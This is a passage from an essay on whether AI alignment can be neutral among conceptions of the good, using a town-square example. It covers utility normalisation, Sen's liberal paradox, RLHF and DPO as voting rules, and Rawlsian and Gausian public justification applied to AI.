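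No observation of what people choose can tell the AI which set of numbers is right. On the first scale, a household in the top row is indifferent between a certain festival and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of rest and an 80 per cent chance of the market, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. On the doubled scale the gamble is worth 4, and so is the festival. More generally, if a household $i$ maximises expected utility, its choices stay the same when we replace $U_i$ with

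$$a_i U_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

The constant $b_i$ doesn't change how the options rank, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. But $a_i$ determines how much weight the household gets, and it could be anything.

People's mistakes don't reveal the scale of their utilities either. In the formula for imperfect choices introduced with Russell's machine, doubling a household's utilities and halving its reliability $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A household that nearly always picks rest may care about it a great deal, or may just choose carefully. An AI that assumed the same $\beta$ for everybody would get definite scales, but it would treat careful people as if they had more at stake.

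By the 1930s many economists had concluded that comparing people's utilities had no scientific basis. Sen quotes Lionel Robbins: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen thinks this asks for too much precision. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's utility on one exact scale. The example of the square doesn't need an exact scale either. If we multiply the first group's utilities by $k$, rest gets $450k$, the festival gets $90k + 445$ and the market gets 450. The festival wins for any $k$ between about 0.06 and 1.24. If the AI had good evidence that $k$ was between 0.5 and 1.2, it would not need a more exact value to know that the festival wins.

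It would still need evidence, and people's reports can mislead. Sen warns that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want less. In a 1944 survey of Bengal, after the famine, widows rarely described their health as indifferent, while widowers complained a great deal about theirs. Similarly, a congregation that lost the square years ago might no longer mind very much, and an AI that measured how much people minded would then give it less.

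### Ways of setting the scales

Designers who cannot measure the scales can fix them by convention. Three common methods give these results in the town.

| Method | What it makes equal for every household | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The gap between its best and worst options | Festival 535, rest 450, market 450 |
| Sum | Its total over all options, with the worst set at 0 | Rest 375, festival 352, market 273 |
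| Variance | How widely its utilities spread around their average | Festival +15, market −5, rest −9 |

The range method leaves the original table unchanged, because every household already has a best option worth 10 and a worst option worth 0. The sum method here gives each household 10 points to divide in proportion to its utilities. A household in the first group puts 8.3 points on rest, because it cares little for either alternative. A household in the second group likes both the market and the festival, so it puts only 5.9 on its favourite. The variance method subtracts each household's average and divides by its standard deviation, so its totals add up to zero.

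All three methods are formally neutral. None of them mentions worship or trade, and swapping the households' utilities for rest and the market would swap the results. But the sum method tends to help people who want one thing and regard everything else as about equally bad, as a strict believer might, while the range method is more favorable to people with an acceptable second choice. Whoever chooses between the methods will affect, perhaps without noticing, how well a demanding religion does against an easygoing one.

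The methods also share a more basic assumption, which is that everyone's stakes count equally. A household that would be mildly disappointed to lose the market gets as much influence as one that thinks losing the day of rest is a catastrophe. This is attractive for the same reason as one person, one vote, and it prevents anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care overall. But treating stakes as equal is a decision about fairness, and people who think some stakes really are greater will disagree with it.

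The range method also allows a proposal that nobody supports to change the winner. Suppose someone proposes a fourth use for the square, a lorry park. The 45 households who want rest rate it 0, the same as the market. The other 55 rate it −10. Their scores now run from −10 to 10, so the AI has to rescale them to fit between 0 and 10. For the traders, rest becomes 5, the festival 8.5 and the market 10. For the 20 festival households, rest becomes 5, the market 7.5 and the festival 10. The new totals are 725 for rest, 587.5 for the festival, 500 for the market and 0 for the lorry park, so rest now wins. The AI could avoid this by always using the same list of options to set the scales, but someone would have to choose the options on that list.

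### Strong neutrality

Suppose the scales are settled somehow, and the AI ranks options by using the households' utilities in some way, though not necessarily by adding them up. Three conditions on its method look harmless:

- It can produce a consistent ranking whatever utilities people have.
- If every individual is equally well off with two options, it ranks them equally (*Pareto indifference*).
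- How it ranks two options depends only on people's utilities for those two (*independence*).

Together these imply *strong neutrality*, the requirement that people's utilities are the only features of options that affect their ranking (Morreau and Weymark, 2016, *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*). The result appears in *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977), which treats principles of this kind as ways of ruling out certain information.

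A short argument shows why the result holds. Suppose that rest gives the households the utilities $\mathbf{a}$ (one number each), that the market gives them $\mathbf{b}$, and that the AI ranks rest higher. If a concert gives them $\mathbf{a}$ and a car show gives them $\mathbf{b}$ in a second situation, the AI must rank the concert higher there. To see why, consider a third situation in which rest and the concert both give $\mathbf{a}$, while the market and the car show both give $\mathbf{b}$. By independence, rest still ranks above the market. By Pareto indifference, the concert ranks level with rest and the car show level with the market, so the concert ranks above the car show. By independence again, the concert must also rank above the car show in the second situation. The argument does not depend on what the four options are.

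Strong neutrality is much more restrictive than it may seem. Suppose the AI can move a noisy bus stop to a place outside Ann's house, which would lower Ann's utility by 10 units and raise that of each of the other 99 households by 1. It can also forbid Ann to sing hymns in her own garden, which would have the same effects on everyone's utility, because the neighbours would enjoy the quiet. Since these effects are the same, a strongly neutral AI has to treat the two proposals alike. If it adds up utilities, it will accept both, since 99 − 10 = 89. If it gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, and that is Ann, it will reject both. It can't move the bus stop but allow the singing because people have a right to worship at home.

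Pareto indifference also requires the AI to ignore tradition when no one's welfare depends on it. Suppose a town has two squares and can keep only one of them quiet on the day of rest. The old square has been quiet on that day for 400 years, and the other opened last spring. If every household would be equally well off either way, the AI must be indifferent between them. A traditionalist might say that 400 years of observance is itself a reason to keep the old square quiet, whether or not anyone living would miss it. The AI would have to ignore this reason, just as it would have to ignore a promise to the town's founders that nobody now cared about.

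A defender can reply that the AI does count customs and rights, insofar as they matter to people. If the households love the old square's silence, their utilities will be higher for it. This reply relies on welfarism, which Ng (1990) defines as the belief that consequences are ultimately good or bad only because of their effects on individual utilities. Welfarism is coherent, and many people who have thought hard about ethics hold it, but it is a view about which reasons count, and someone who believes in rights or tradition for their own sake rejects it. Sen calls "neutrality" a flattering name for what is "only an informational restriction".

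Designers could restore rights by giving each person the final say over certain matters. That would break both of the conditions this section began with, since Ann would have special power over some options and not others. It would also sometimes conflict with what everybody wants, as Sen proved in 1970 with his liberal paradox. Suppose there is one spare ticket to the festival, which Ann or Ben could use. Ann disapproves of festivals, so she would most like nobody to go, but she would rather go herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to go, because he thinks it would do her good, but he would rather go himself than waste the ticket.

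| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nobody goes | Ann goes | Ben goes |
| Ben | Ann goes | Ben goes | Nobody goes |

If Ann has the final say over whether she goes, "nobody goes" ranks above "Ann goes". If Ben has the same right, "Ben goes" ranks above "nobody goes". But both of them prefer "Ann goes" to "Ben goes", so the ranking is circular. Comparing their utilities more carefully would not remove the conflict, because Ann's claim to decide how she spends her evening doesn't depend on how strongly Ben feels about it. Sen's remedy is to decide when liberty should take priority over satisfying desires, taking into account what the people concerned would accept. That decision requires political values as well as preferences.

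Strong neutrality also leaves out the units of measurement. Morreau and Weymark give an example with two people, whose utilities are 40 and 70 under one option and 50 and 50 under another. A society might prefer the first option because its total is higher. If everyone's welfare really halved, the utilities would become 20 and 35 under the first option and 25 and 25 under the second, and the society might now prefer the second because the first would leave someone desperately badly off. But if the unit of measurement were then halved too, the numbers would return to their original values, and a rule based only on the numbers would have to rank the options as it did before welfare fell. Morreau and Weymark therefore include the scale in the rule's input.

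### The voting rule in preference training

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A *reward model* learns to give the answers scores that predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. People disagree about which answers are better, but the usual reward model applies the same formula to every pair, as if everyone had the same utilities and their choices differed only through random error. The pooled data usually don't record who made which comparison.

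Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that such a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which in this setting is the average probability that people prefer an answer to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves a slightly simplified version of the theorem. If the town's 100 households compared the three answers about how to use the square, the festival would win 55 per cent of comparisons with rest and 65 per cent with the market, an average of 60 per cent. Rest and the market would each average 45 per cent. These are the earlier scores of 120, 90 and 90 divided by 200.

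The developers may not have thought of their method as an election, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need to know about it. Training would make the assistant mention the grant less. Adding up utilities could give the opposite result. If 80 students each gain 1 unit when the grant is left out and 20 each lose 10, the net loss is 120 units.

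The Borda count also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose a craft market is added to the town's options and everyone ranks it just below the ordinary market. Each household now gives its four options three, two, one and zero points, from first to last. The market scores 45 + 3 × 35 + 2 × 20 = 190, and the festival 2 × 45 + 35 + 3 × 20 = 185. So the market wins, although 65 households still prefer the festival to it. A company that collected comparisons of many similar answers could unintentionally change the result in the same way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that training on preferences is not "value-neutral", because every such method contains a rule for collective decisions. This is right, though the rule here is formally neutral, and the result depends on the choice of rule and of options.

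Developers could deliberately choose a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that the rule depends on the loss function, the formula that measures a reward model's errors during training. It also presents loss functions that correspond to other voting rules.

The match with Borda is also looser than it sounds for some newer methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, point out that the result depends on the model's probabilities before training as well as on people's comparisons. The trained model gives answer $x$ with probability

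$$\pi(x) \propto \rho(x)\, s_x^{1/\lambda},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is its probability before training, $s_x$ is a strength calculated from the comparisons, and $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how close the model stays to where it started. DPO ranks answers as Borda does if everyone submits a full ranking and all answers start out equally likely.

Suppose 55 people prefer an answer that recommends rest and 45 prefer one that recommends the market, and $\lambda$ has its usual value of 0.1. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model recommends rest 88 per cent of the time. But if the model starts out recommending the market 99 per cent of the time, it still does so 93 per cent of the time after training, despite the majority for rest. If the 55 had preferred the market instead, it would recommend the market almost always. Swapping the two answers on every ballot therefore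 does not swap their probabilities, so DPO, as a way of counting ballots, is not formally neutral unless the model starts out evenly balanced. If the ballots are evenly split, training leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, and the model's earlier training breaks the tie.

Holliday and colleagues also found that DPO sometimes responds perversely to new voters. They used an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 sets of rankings, each from about 17 people ranking four answers. In one case, adding a person who ranked an answer first reduced its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. At the usual setting, similarly perverse responses occurred in about 14 to 20 per cent of the cases where one person could make a noticeable difference, though those cases were a minority of the dataset. The effects were negligible when all four answers started out equally likely. The calculations treat the answers as unrelated,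 which is not true in a real model, but the researchers saw almost all of the same effects when they trained real models with DPO.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Ignoring the pull toward the starting model, it would choose the festival in the town, with or without the craft market. But Holliday and colleagues show that its results can depend on the order in which developers use the data. In one example, they split the people who had ranked four answers into two groups and trained on one group after the other. Nearly all the probability went to one answer under one order and to a different answer under the other. At one setting, at least 18 per cent of the sets of rankings could be split so that the order made a measurable difference. DPO does not have this problem. When the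 problem occurs, how much a person's vote counts can depend on when the developers use it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind anonymity.

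## Whether the case for neutrality can itself be neutral

Even if no rule for the town square is neutral in every sense, the designers might be able to defend the rule they chose without relying on anything that a household disputes. A general argument suggests that they can't:

1. An alignment target must settle what the AI does when conceptions of the good conflict.
2. Choosing a way to settle these conflicts requires a reason.
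3. For any such reason, some conception of the good rejects it.
4. Therefore no alignment target is neutral in justification among all conceptions of the good.

The conclusion does not follow on Patten's definition of neutral justification, because people can reject a reason even if it doesn't judge the worth of any conception of the good. Suppose the designers make the three groups take turns because every household has an equal claim to public land. A household might reject this reason because it believes that all land belongs to God. But the designers have not ranked worship against trade, so their justification is still neutral in Patten's sense.

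The argument works if a neutral justification must be one that people can accept whatever their conception of the good. Some neutralists ask for something close to this. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, the philosopher Charles Larmore wants "a neutral justification of neutrality", which reasonable people with different views of the good life could accept. He criticises John Stuart Mill for defending neutral laws by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute. This stricter test deserves attention because designers can tell a believer that they have not judged her religion without giving her a reason she can accept.

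### Testing the premises

The first premise has exceptions. A spelling checker can serve a monk and a merchant equally well, because correcting one's spelling doesn't hinder the other. A personal assistant that does what its owner asks is not an exception, because the owner may ask it to book the square for a market every week. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we cannot say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. A transparent system that does almost exactly what its owners want may still serve them at other people's expense. An assistant that always obeys its owner settles the conflict over the square in the owner's favour, so the premise holds for any AI whose actions matter to people who want incompatible things.

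The designers could try to avoid the second premise by choosing a target at random. But somebody would have to decide which targets to include in the draw, and anyone who asked why they should live with the result would have to be told why a draw was fair. If the designers instead refused to explain their choice, they would have no justification for it, and therefore no neutral one.

Whether the third premise is true depends on which conceptions of the good we count. If we count every imaginable conception, it is trivially true, since for any reason we can invent a creed that rejects it. If we count only conceptions that people actually hold, it is a factual claim that could be true in one place and false in another. All 100 households may agree that the rule for the square should prevent fights. But among several billion people, some think that a fight for the true faith is better than a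 compromise, and someone probably rejects any given reason.

### One rule accepted for different reasons

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that people can have good reason to accept the same rule even if they share no reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a principle on which a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it, and these reasons may differ. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, both have reason to trade, even if neither understands the other's tastes. In the town, the worshippers might accept taking turns because their scriptures command peace with neighbours, and the traders because quarrels drive customers away.

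This exposes a gap in the argument. The third premise says that every reason $r$ for a rule has some conception $c$ that rejects it. To show that the rule is unacceptable to someone, we need a single conception that rejects every reason for it, and that does not follow:

$$\forall r\,\exists c\; \mathrm{Rejects}(c,r) \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; \exists c\,\forall r\; \mathrm{Rejects}(c,r)$$

The traders may reject the worshippers' reason for taking turns, and the worshippers may reject the traders', while both accept the rule.

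However, several rules may pass this test. Suppose that without any rule, quarrels would leave each group only a few usable days in the square each year.

| Rule | Days for the 50 trading households | Days for the 30 worshipping households | Days for the 20 festival households |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal turns | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Turns in proportion to numbers | 26 | 16 | 10 |

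Every group does better under either of the last two rules than with no rule, but the traders prefer the proportional rule and the others prefer equal turns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Gaus accepted that argument alone will leave a choice among many rules that are better than anarchy, and thought that societies settle on one as their norms evolve. Designers who have to switch on an AI next month can't wait for that, so they need a further reason to choose between the rules, and someone may reject that reason too.

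It is also possible that no rule passes. One household may believe that it would sin by agreeing to any trade in the town on the holy day. Gaus asked what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments. Such reasoning probably wouldn't change the household's view, because the household may already have reasoned carefully from its scriptures. Jonathan Quong, another political philosopher, doubts that a public as varied as Gaus's could agree on any rules.

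Quong also objects that the convergence approach assumes that reasons are relative to persons, which many people deny. The believer may think that a neighbour with a different scripture is mistaken in believing he has a reason to take turns. Defenders of convergence can answer that she only has to see that his reasoning makes sense by his own standards. She can do that without agreeing with him, but she still has to accept a view about reasons, and her religion may not include that view.

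Gaus's idea therefore shows that everyone could accept a rule even if every reason for it is controversial. Whether such a rule exists depends on who has to accept it. A town of fairly tolerant households may find one, but the designers of an AI that billions of people use probably won't.

### Whether scepticism supports neutrality

A sceptic may hope to avoid the problem by defending neutrality without a moral reason. On this view, no way of life is truly better than another, so a state or an AI should not promote one. The political philosopher Bruce Ackerman wrote in this spirit that there is "no moral meaning hidden in the bowels of the universe".

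One argument for neutrality is that the state should not act on a view about which way of life is best, because nobody can know which is best. Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, discusses two objections to it from George Sher, a critic of neutrality. Sher argues that if we cannot know that virtue is better than vice, we also cannot know what justice demands or what rights people have, and most neutralists want to keep justice and rights. He also points out that the argument needs the premise that states should not act on claims that nobody can know to be true. That premise is itself a claim about what states should do, so a thorough sceptic can't rely on it.

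Moral error theory has the same problem. A councillor who comes to believe it will stop thinking that God has a claim on the square, but she will also stop thinking that the households have a claim to equal treatment. If she loves markets, the theory gives her no moral reason to vote for anything else. Error theory removes the objection that a neutral town neglects what is truly good. But if no moral claim is true, then it isn't true that we morally ought to be neutral, so the theory also removes the moral objection to favouritism.

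Carroll nevertheless tries to find a sceptical argument that works. He imagines asking someone for the reason behind a moral claim, then for the reason behind that reason, until they have none left. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is wrong to wear pink. One believes it is wrong to wear any colour but black, and the other that it is wrong to wear the colour of one's own skin. If neither can give a further reason, Carroll's sceptic has no basis for preferring either principle, but this is not in itself a reason to treat them equally. A donkey halfway between two identical piles of hay has no reason to prefer one of them, and it does nothing wrong by eating from whichever it likes.

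The best sceptical defence relies on what people want. Carroll gives the example of someone who wants to be on the other side of a closed door. We can tell this person that opening the door and walking through will work, without saying that being on the other side is morally good. Similarly, we can tell the town's three groups that each will get more of what it wants by taking turns than by fighting. Carroll draws on the economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier, who studied what rational people would agree to if they bargained in pursuit of their own aims. Carroll argues that, under certain minimal conditions, any such bargain would include a principle of state neutrality.

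The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that facts can support a principle only with the help of another principle. He could say that "quarrels leave everyone worse off, so take turns" relies on the principle that people should do what satisfies their preferences. An error theorist can accept that principle as practical advice, because error theory is only about morality. Someone who doubted every claim about what people should do could still predict that the groups will get more of what they want if they take turns, and leave them to act on it. So the sceptic can still offer the groups an arrangement, though it is closer to a truce than to a principle of justice.

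A truce like this may not survive a change in the balance of power. If the traders could easily hold the square by force on 40 days a year, they would have no reason to accept 17. Carroll's minimal conditions would have to exclude such cases. The owners of a very powerful AI could be in the traders' position, since they might get what they want without anyone else's agreement.

Carroll raises another difficulty, which is that bargaining may never settle. Suppose the town's three groups are dividing up the 52 days of rest, and any two of them can outvote the third. The worshippers and the traders agree to take 26 each. The festival households then offer the worshippers 30 and keep 22 for themselves, so the traders offer the festival households 26. This can go on forever, because in any division some group has some days, and the other two can both gain by taking those days and sharing them.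 Even if every sensible bargain includes neutral rules, the groups still need something to make them stop bargaining.

The neutrality Carroll derives is also neutrality of consequences, not of justification. This makes sense, since people bargaining over the square care more about how often they can use it than about why officials let them. But it leaves the sceptic with a form of neutrality that is hard to define and even harder to achieve.

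People who are unsure whether any moral claims are true, whom Carroll calls weak sceptics, might want a society in which people can try out many ways of life, in case one of them is right. Dworkin, who was not a sceptic, defended people's freedom to choose their ideals because he thought the choice supremely important. On Carroll's reading, part of the point of that freedom is likewise that we might find the good. This possibility is a more promising basis for neutrality than error theory. But it is less suited to people who believe God has already told them the best way to live than to people who are still looking for it.

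### Neutrality based on values that are not neutral

Rawls's first theory of justice, published in 1971, did not rely on scepticism. He imagined people choosing principles for their society in an *original position*, where they don't know their social position, their talents or their conception of the good. They want more "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, because these are useful for almost any plan of life. The original position looks neutral because nobody can favour their own religion without knowing which it is.

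The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in a 1973 review that the original position is not neutral. Patten quotes his complaint that it presupposes an individualistic conception of the good, on which the best that a person can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path" within the limits of other people's rights. A believer, for example, may wish above all to live in a town where people keep the day of rest together. Liberty and income will help her keep the day herself, but they do much less to give her such a town. A theory that measures everyone's prospects in these goods therefore better suits people with more private aims.

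Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher who defends liberalism, replied that people need liberty and resources for communal ways of life too. Monasteries and communes need land and money, and their members can pool what they have. This is a good reply when the people who want a shared way of life can create it among themselves, but it is weaker when they need people who don't want it to take part, as the believer does if the traders live in her town.

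The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. A referee may refuse to favour either team because she cares about fair play, and nobody expects her to be neutral between fair play and cheating. Similarly, a liberal can be neutral between a life of worship and a life of trade without being neutral about liberalism.

Patten develops this idea by calling neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning it follows from other values that make no claim to be neutral. He imagines the United States staying neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is itself neutral. In his own theory, neutrality follows from the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination, which means living by one's own conception of the good. Nagel's objection does not apply to this theory, because Patten never claims to start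 from a neutral position. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) similarly concedes that neutral justification may be possible for AI if we accept that it rests on particular values such as tolerance.

This value explains why Patten excludes conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Accommodating these conceptions would deny other people the opportunity on which the case for neutrality depends. Patten says that someone who holds such a conception and demands neutral treatment contradicts himself, because he insists on an opportunity that he wants the state to deny to others. This is right if the person appeals to fairness. A zealot who says only that the state should obey God does not contradict himself, but he isn't asking for neutrality either.

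Waldron and Patten do not refute the four-step argument, at least in its stricter form. They accept that some people will reject the basis of neutrality but deny that this makes neutrality pointless, which seems the most sensible response. A town that treats worship and trade alike because it values self-determination still differs from a town that wants trade to win. But the first town can't tell the zealot that it has taken no position on anything he cares about.

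### Neutrality among reasonable people

Rawls's later work tries to base political principles on values that people with very different outlooks could share. He asks how there can be a just and stable society of free and equal citizens who are, in a phrase that *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes, "profoundly divided by reasonable religious, philosophical, and moral doctrines". His answer, political liberalism, uses three technical terms:

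- *Reasonable* people are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. They also accept the *burdens of judgment*, which are the difficulties that lead honest and capable people to different conclusions about how to live. For example, evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people's experiences affect how they weigh one value against another.
- An *overlapping consensus* exists when people with different reasonable conceptions of the good support the same political principles, each for reasons found within their own conception.
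- *Public reason* is a way of arguing about basic political questions that relies on values all reasonable citizens can accept, such as equal liberty and equality of opportunity. It excludes appeals to scripture, and also to controversial secular theories such as utilitarianism.

Rawls's overlapping consensus resembles Gaus's convergence in that people may support the same principles for different ultimate reasons. But Rawls also wants them to share a public case for those principles, which Gaus considers unnecessary.

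Political liberals can answer the general argument by granting that every reason for neutrality conflicts with some conception of the good, but denying that every such reason conflicts with a *reasonable* one. Anyone who is reasonable in Rawls's sense accepts that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation, so the designers can appeal to these values without losing anyone whose agreement they need.

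Rawls also applies the requirement only to constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and freedom of religion, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income. On other questions, citizens may vote according to their religion. The use of the square on the day of rest is probably one of these other questions, so Rawls would let the worshippers vote for quiet because God commands it, though he would not let anyone ban the traders' religion on that ground. Kent Greenawalt doubts that this line is clear, since almost anything a government does affects people's rights or resources. Quong would apply public reason to ordinary laws as well.

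Critics object that the word "reasonable" hides a value judgment. If reasonable people are defined as those who accept certain liberal values, their agreement on those values is no surprise. The philosopher David Estlund illustrates the worry with a principle on which moral principles are valid only if a man called Albert endorses them. Albert endorses this one, so it passes its own test, but that gives the rest of us no reason to listen to him. To be better than Albert's principle, political liberalism has to rest on the merit of its values, not just on the agreement of people selected for holding them.

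Joseph Raz poses a related dilemma. If political liberals count people's views more or less as they are, racists could block a law against discrimination. If they count only the views of people with the right values and good reasoning, they could say which principles are correct without appealing to agreement. Defenders can look for a middle position that idealises people's views only in part. They can also point out that "unreasonable" is a technical term and that the people it describes keep their basic rights, so a man who wants to force everyone to worship may still worship, speak and vote.

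The judgment about burdens is harder for some believers to accept than the one about fairness. A person may believe that God has made the truth obvious and that everyone who rejects it does so out of pride. They might be willing to live on fair terms with unbelievers, but would not agree that honest and capable people end up as unbelievers. Reasonable believers still don't have to doubt their faith. In *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, Edenberg (2025) argues that political liberals should take no position on how disagreement with equally capable people affects the justification of one's beliefs. That lets political liberalism include more believers, but not those who deny that any honest disagreement exists.

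The critics are therefore right that political liberals make a value judgment. Rawls does so openly, building his theory on the premise that citizens are free and equal. The criticism undermines only the claim that political liberalism is neutral among all conceptions of the good.

### Disagreement about justice

Political liberals also have to explain why they treat disagreement about the good differently from disagreement about justice. Quong (2005), in *Disagreement, asymmetry, and liberal legitimacy*, sets out this "asymmetry objection". Political liberals conclude that the state should not act on any view of how to live, because reasonable people disagree deeply about it. Yet they let the state collect taxes and make laws on abortion, even though reasonable people also disagree deeply about justice.

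Quong replies that these are different kinds of disagreement. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014) illustrates the difference with two of Quong's examples. In the first, Mike and Sara disagree about recreational drugs. Mike relies on the word of God, while Sara is an atheist who thinks morality concerns only how we treat other people. Quong calls their disagreement *foundational* because they share no standard by which to settle it. In the second, Tony and Sara disagree about whether a government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. Tony cares most about religious freedom and Sara about equal opportunity, but each accepts that the other's value matters. This disagreement is *justificatory* because they share premises but differ over the conclusion.

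If Tony wins a fair vote, Sara can see that the law rests on a value she holds too, so Quong thinks we can reasonably expect her to accept it. If Mike wins, the law rests on a religion she rejects. Quong argues that reasonable people's disagreements about justice are always justificatory, because they by definition share the basic political values, while their disagreements about the good life are almost always foundational.

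Fowler and Stemplowska ask which values two people must share before the state may act on either one's view of justice. Suppose Alice thinks that privacy at work is an important value and Rob thinks it has no value, though both believe in freedom and equality. If they need to accept each other's specific values, their disagreement about justice is foundational, and the state may not act on either view. The state then couldn't settle many ordinary political disputes. If agreement on freedom and equality is enough, Rob may lose to a law based on a value he rejects, and we can tell him only that he shares some general values with Alice and that the vote was fair. But people who disagree about religion can also believe in freedom and equality and agree to a vote.

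Quong could add that each side must give the other's values a plausible weight. But Sara may object more strongly to the weight Tony gives religious freedom than to some religious claim another neighbour makes, so it is unclear why she has to accept a law based on the first but not the second. Quong has found a real difference between typical disputes about justice and religion, since people who argue about taxes usually share more premises. But it looks like a difference of degree, and it doesn't seem to match exactly the distinction political liberals need.

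*A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further and argues that reasonable people can disagree about reciprocity itself, the commitment to fair terms that underlies Rawls's account of legitimacy. A political liberal can answer that people who reject reciprocity are not reasonable in the technical sense. This answer keeps the theory consistent, but only by relying again on the value judgment in the definition of "reasonable".

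### Principles for AI that people can endorse

Gabriel applies these ideas to alignment, arguing that even if designers had discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't expect to convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful machine would impose it on people who disagreed. He therefore thinks designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs.

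Developers could align each AI with the principles of justice that its society already accepts. Gabriel thinks this approach has limits, because some oppressive practices are popular, societies conflict with one another, and advanced AI may be hard to divide along national borders. He looks instead for a global overlapping consensus and thinks human rights are the best candidate. One person may support a right against violence because they believe human life is sacred, another because the right is part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because it promotes welfare.

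Gabriel considers it perhaps premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support, but give little guidance on what an AI should do when nobody is in danger. Rights to food, health care and education would give more guidance, but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But interpretations of these principles varied, companies had written a large share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

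He also suggests asking which principles people would choose for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up this proposal and notes that the public can evaluate principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices. The veil would stop the traders from choosing a principle because it favours trade. But Nagel's objection applies here too, because the believer has to set aside what she regards as the most important thing she knows and choose as if she might believe anything.

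In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems that help run a society's major institutions need a public justification. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, make justification central to alignment in general. They argue that two common targets, human intentions and the ideal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several parties. An assistant that helps the traders set up at dawn may ruin the worshippers' morning, and telling it to be helpful and harmless does not settle which group should take priority. Gabriel and Keeling also think the usual arguments for these targets are of the wrong kind, because they aren't addressed to the people the AI's actions affect. In their view, the right target is the set of principles that a fair process produces, and these principles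 can vary with the context.

Appealing to a fair process improves on asking only what an AI's owner wants, but it raises the same problem again, because people disagree about which processes are fair. Gabriel noted in 2020 that some people judge fairness only by how a decision is made, while others also consider who gains and loses from it. A believer who thinks revelation should decide such matters will not accept the result of a negotiation just because everyone had a say. Gabriel and Keeling can reply that they seek public justification in a pluralistic society, which never required everybody's agreement.

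Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, are less confident that any way of involving people in training will be enough. They compare AI systems with public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions without asking everyone first. People have reason to accept these decisions if elected bodies oversee them indirectly and the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications that others can challenge. An AI that allocated the square could meet this standard by explaining each decision and letting households appeal. The appeals would still need a standard for reasonable justification, but the town could correct particular mistakes without first agreeing on a complete set of principles.

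A target of the kind Gabriel and Keeling want would leave out some conceptions of the good, though not all in the same way. Suppose its principles rest on the freedom and equality of persons.

| Conception of the good | Can its followers live by it? | Can they accept the basis of the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the holy day and let others trade | Yes | Yes |
| Live apart from the modern world | Largely, if members are free to leave | Yes, if they respect outsiders as equals |
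| Treat a river as having the same claims as a person | Partly, since others may dam the river | Only if they can defend basic rules by the claims of persons |
| Tolerate unbelievers, but regard all unbelief as dishonest | Yes | Not if it requires the burdens of judgment |
| Make everyone worship | Only the part that concerns their own worship | No |
| Keep one race in power | No, because it requires other people's subjection | No |

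The AI could still help all these people with their shopping, and perhaps with a sermon or a campaign to protect the river. But those who can't accept the basis for its neutrality lose the ability to see its decisions as justified by their own standards. Most of us would gladly impose that loss on people who want to rule over others. The complaint of the tolerant believer, who is willing to live peacefully with everybody and differs from Rawls only about why other people disagree, is harder to dismiss.

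The list of those left out is also likely to be longer worldwide than in one liberal democracy. Rawls took his political values from the public culture of constitutional democracies, and many people live in societies with a different public culture. Designers of a global AI could exclude fewer conceptions of the good by relying on fewer and weaker principles, such as a ban on violence. But a ban on violence would not settle whether the AI should give the square to the worshippers, the traders or the musicians.

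## The perfectionist objection that some ways of life are better

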